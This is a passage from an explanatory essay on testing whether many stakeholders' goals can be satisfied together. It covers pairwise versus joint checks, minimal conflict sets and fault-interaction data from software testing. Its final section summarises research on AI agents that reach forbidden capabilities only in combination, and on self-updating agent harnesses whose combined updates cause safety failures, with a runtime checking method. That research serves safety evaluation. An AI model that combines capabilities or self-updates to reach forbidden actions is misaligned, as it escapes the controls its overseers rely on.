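Checking more decisions at a time does not necessarily help. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (Bodirsky, 2026) discusses a broad family of problems that generalise map colouring. For any problem in this family, if checking some fixed number of decisions at a time always gives the right answer, then checking three at a time does too. When colouring maps with three colours, no fixed number is enough for every map.

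### How many checks 100 stakeholders need

When we know nothing useful about the shape of the demands, the number of checks grows quickly:

| Procedure | Number of checks | What passing proves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare everyone with one central member | 99 | Each of the others can agree with that member |
| Check every pair | 4,950 | No conflict set has two members |
| Check every triple | 161,700 | No conflict set has two or three members |
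| Check every group of two to six | About 1.27 billion | No conflict set has two to six members |
| Search for an outcome that suits everyone | 1 | The whole group can agree |

The 100 stakeholders who each accepted only the points on one line would pass the first two procedures and fail the others. A group of 101 departments that each need 1% of a budget would pass every procedure except the joint search.

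A search for an outcome that suits 100 stakeholders can take much longer than a search for one that suits two, so the numbers are not a fair measure of the work. But if the list of possible outcomes has 1,000 entries, a joint search needs at most 100,000 yes-or-no answers, one from each stakeholder about each outcome. Comparing all the pairs could require the same answers, and once we have them, we only have to look for an outcome with 100 yeses.

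One outcome can also settle many pairs at once. If 60 of the 100 stakeholders accept it, then all 1,770 pairs among them can agree, and so can all 34,220 triples. It therefore makes sense to look for popular outcomes before checking pairs one by one. Checking pairs is most useful early, when we suspect that two particular stakeholders are far apart, because if they cannot agree, no larger search is needed.

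### Proving that a group can or cannot agree

An outcome that suits all 100 stakeholders proves that their goals can be satisfied together. To check such an outcome, we ask each stakeholder whether they accept it. The check is the same whether the outcome came from an exhaustive search, an AI system or a lucky guess.

A minimal conflict set is a certificate of failure, but we still have to show that its members have no outcome in common. If the list of outcomes is short, we can name someone who rejects each one. For the housemates at a tolerance of 0.3, Ben rejects Morning, Cleo rejects Midday, Ana rejects Evening, and all three reject the two lukewarm programmes. Sometimes arithmetic is enough, as when eleven departments need a total of 110% of the budget. For many large problems, however, no known method guarantees a short proof of failure.

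A larger conflicting group would prove the same thing, but a minimal one is easier to check and shows more clearly what to change. Loosening any one of its goals to allow one outcome that satisfies all the others ends that conflict.

These certificates also differ in which changes can invalidate them. Adding an option, such as an extra meeting slot, can end a conflict, but an outcome that everyone already accepts remains acceptable to them. A new stakeholder can reject that outcome, but can end a conflict among the existing members only by bringing new options.

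### Finding a conflict by deletion

Once we know that a group of n stakeholders cannot agree, we can find a minimal conflict set in n more tests. We remove members one at a time, test the rest each time, and put back anyone whose removal lets the rest agree. Teh and Goldberg do this for mixtures of AI systems. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes the general procedure, which computer scientists call shrinking.

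Suppose five colleagues need a day for a meeting:

| Day | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wednesday | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thursday | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friday | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair has a day in common, but no day suits all five. The procedure runs as follows:

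1. Remove Ana. No day suits Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, so Ana stays out.
2. Remove Ben. No day suits Cleo, Dan and Eve, so Ben stays out.
3. Remove Cleo. Monday suits Dan and Eve, so Cleo goes back in.
4. Remove Dan. Tuesday suits Cleo and Eve, so Dan goes back in.
5. Remove Eve. Wednesday suits Cleo and Dan, so Eve goes back in.

Cleo, Dan and Eve are left, and they form a minimal conflict set. One pass is enough because if a group can agree, so can any part of it. Cleo went back in because the others who remained at that point could agree without her. Later removals can only make that group smaller, so Dan and Eve can still agree at the end.

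The result depends on the order. If we start with Eve and work backwards, we end up with Ana, Ben and Cleo, who are also a minimal conflict set. So if the colleagues see only the first result and excuse Dan from the meeting, they still won't find a day. Excusing Cleo would solve both conflicts, because everyone else can come on Monday.

For 100 stakeholders, the procedure takes 100 tests, whatever the size of the conflict set. Testing every possible group would take about 10³⁰. If the conflict set is small, we can use fewer tests by adding stakeholders in a fixed order and finding the first one whose addition makes agreement impossible. That person must belong to the conflict set. We can find them in seven tests by repeatedly halving the range, then keep them in the group and look for the next member among those who came before. Finding a conflict set of three takes little more than 20 tests.

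Software can also save work by starting from a smaller group of demands. *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* describes a program that proves a set of demands is contradictory, uses the proof to narrow the set, then tests the remaining demands one by one. On large problems whose proofs were not too hard, it was at least six times as fast as earlier methods.

### When the joint search is too hard

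Each test in the deletion procedure is a search for a joint outcome, which can be intractable. Cohen and Jeavons (2006) explain in *The Complexity of Constraint Languages* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of regions, which need not fit on a flat map, can be coloured with three colours so that all neighbours differ. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign three colours to a hundred regions. Good software can still solve many large cases, but no known method is fast on all of them.

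With two colours, the problem is easy. We colour one region red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on until every region is coloured or two neighbours match. This works even when the smallest set of conflicting demands is very large. In a ring of 101 regions, any 100 of the "must differ" demands can be met together but all 101 cannot, and going round the ring once reveals the conflict. So a problem can be easy to solve as a whole even when checking small groups of demands would reveal no conflict. The same is true of systems of linear equations, where standard algebra quickly finds a contradiction even if it involves many equations.

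Checking whether a mixture of AI systems can satisfy every stakeholder is also usually manageable. When each stakeholder sets a limit on average performance, linear programming can find a mixture that meets all the limits or prove that none exists, even for thousands of stakeholders.

For a shared language model, the outcomes may be all the replies it could write, and no search can cover them. Finding a reply that everyone accepts shows that the group is compatible, but if the search finds none, either the group is incompatible or the search missed one. The deletion procedure cannot correct for a missed reply. If a test wrongly finds that the remaining members cannot agree, the procedure may leave out somebody essential to the conflict and return a group that could agree. Checks of pairs have the same weakness, since failing to find a reply that suits two people does not prove that none exists.

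### Do most failures involve only a few parts?

A practical defence of checking small groups is that large minimal conflict sets may be rare. The best evidence comes from software testing, where researchers have counted how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault. For example, two conditions are needed if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyses 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compares them with earlier studies. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives results for five kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of faults that needed no more than a given number of conditions.

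| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

Testing every pair of conditions would therefore have found most of the faults, but missed 3% of those in medical devices and 38% of those in network security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls the general pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six. On another page, NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

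These counts may make complicated faults look rarer than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a fault that needs six unusual conditions at once may never be noticed. But some of the browser and server reports were ambiguous, and the researchers counted conservatively, so some of those faults may have needed fewer conditions than the table lists. Kuhn and colleagues caution that nobody can know beforehand how many conditions the faults in a new system will need.

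Testing larger combinations is also easier for software than for stakeholders, because one test of a program sets all its inputs at once and so covers many combinations. In an example from Bryce and colleagues, a system has 20 settings with five options each. Testing every combination would take about 95 trillion tests, but as few as 45 can cover every pair of options. With stakeholders, one outcome can show that many groups are able to agree only if many people accept it. Groups that cannot agree on any outcome still have to be checked separately.

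The rule of six might hold for many conflicts between goals, but it fails whenever enough people share a fixed resource, as the eleven departments do. Nobody seems to have measured the sizes of minimal conflict sets among real stakeholders, as these researchers did for software faults.

### Combinations of capabilities and updates in AI agents

Research on AI agents provides closer and more recent evidence, though it concerns the safety of components rather than the compatibility of goals. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents agents by their capabilities, with rules for which capabilities together make another available. Suppose one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and having both makes a forbidden capability f available. Neither agent can reach f alone, but together they can. Spera uses this example to prove that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce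 an unsafe one.

A graph with arrows from one capability to another cannot represent this danger unless we add artificial points that stand for combinations of capabilities. Any chain of arrows that leads to f starts at a single capability, so any agent with that capability could already reach f alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical idea was already familiar in logic and computer security.

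This is a limit on what such a graph can represent, and a joint test of the two agents would still reveal the problem. But if a rule needs three capabilities and three agents have one each, every test of two agents will pass. Spera also proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, the counterpart of a minimal conflict set.

If we know all the rules, testing the whole group is easy. We start with everything the agents can do, add whatever the rules make available, and repeat until nothing new appears. But developers may not know all the rules. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that rules requiring several capabilities are common, but it does not show that many of them are dangerous.

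In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for three-way failures directly. They studied agents that keep updating their own memory, instructions, skills and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. For each set of three updates, they tested eight configurations: no updates, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. They counted a set as eligible only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the first seven. They did not design any of the updates to cause harm.

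| Benchmark | Pairs that failed | Triples that failed although every smaller combination was safe |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

Checking pairs would therefore have missed 18 failures on these two benchmarks. The rates were 10.9% of eligible triples on AgentDojo and 0.5% on Agent Security Bench. The AgentDojo tests used 60 variants of a single kind of request and only 11 updates, so many of the 138 triples were very similar. A third benchmark had only nine eligible triples, too few to analyse. Zhang and colleagues say they were testing whether such failures can occur, not estimating how common they are in deployed systems.

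The number of possible combinations grows with every update, so Zhang and colleagues propose checking a combination only when an agent is about to act on it. Across all three benchmarks, their method left three of the 43 pairwise failures, while checking every action left one. Their method required checks on only 20% to 34% of actions. For stakeholders, the equivalent would be to check everyone a decision affects, all together, when someone has to make that decision.
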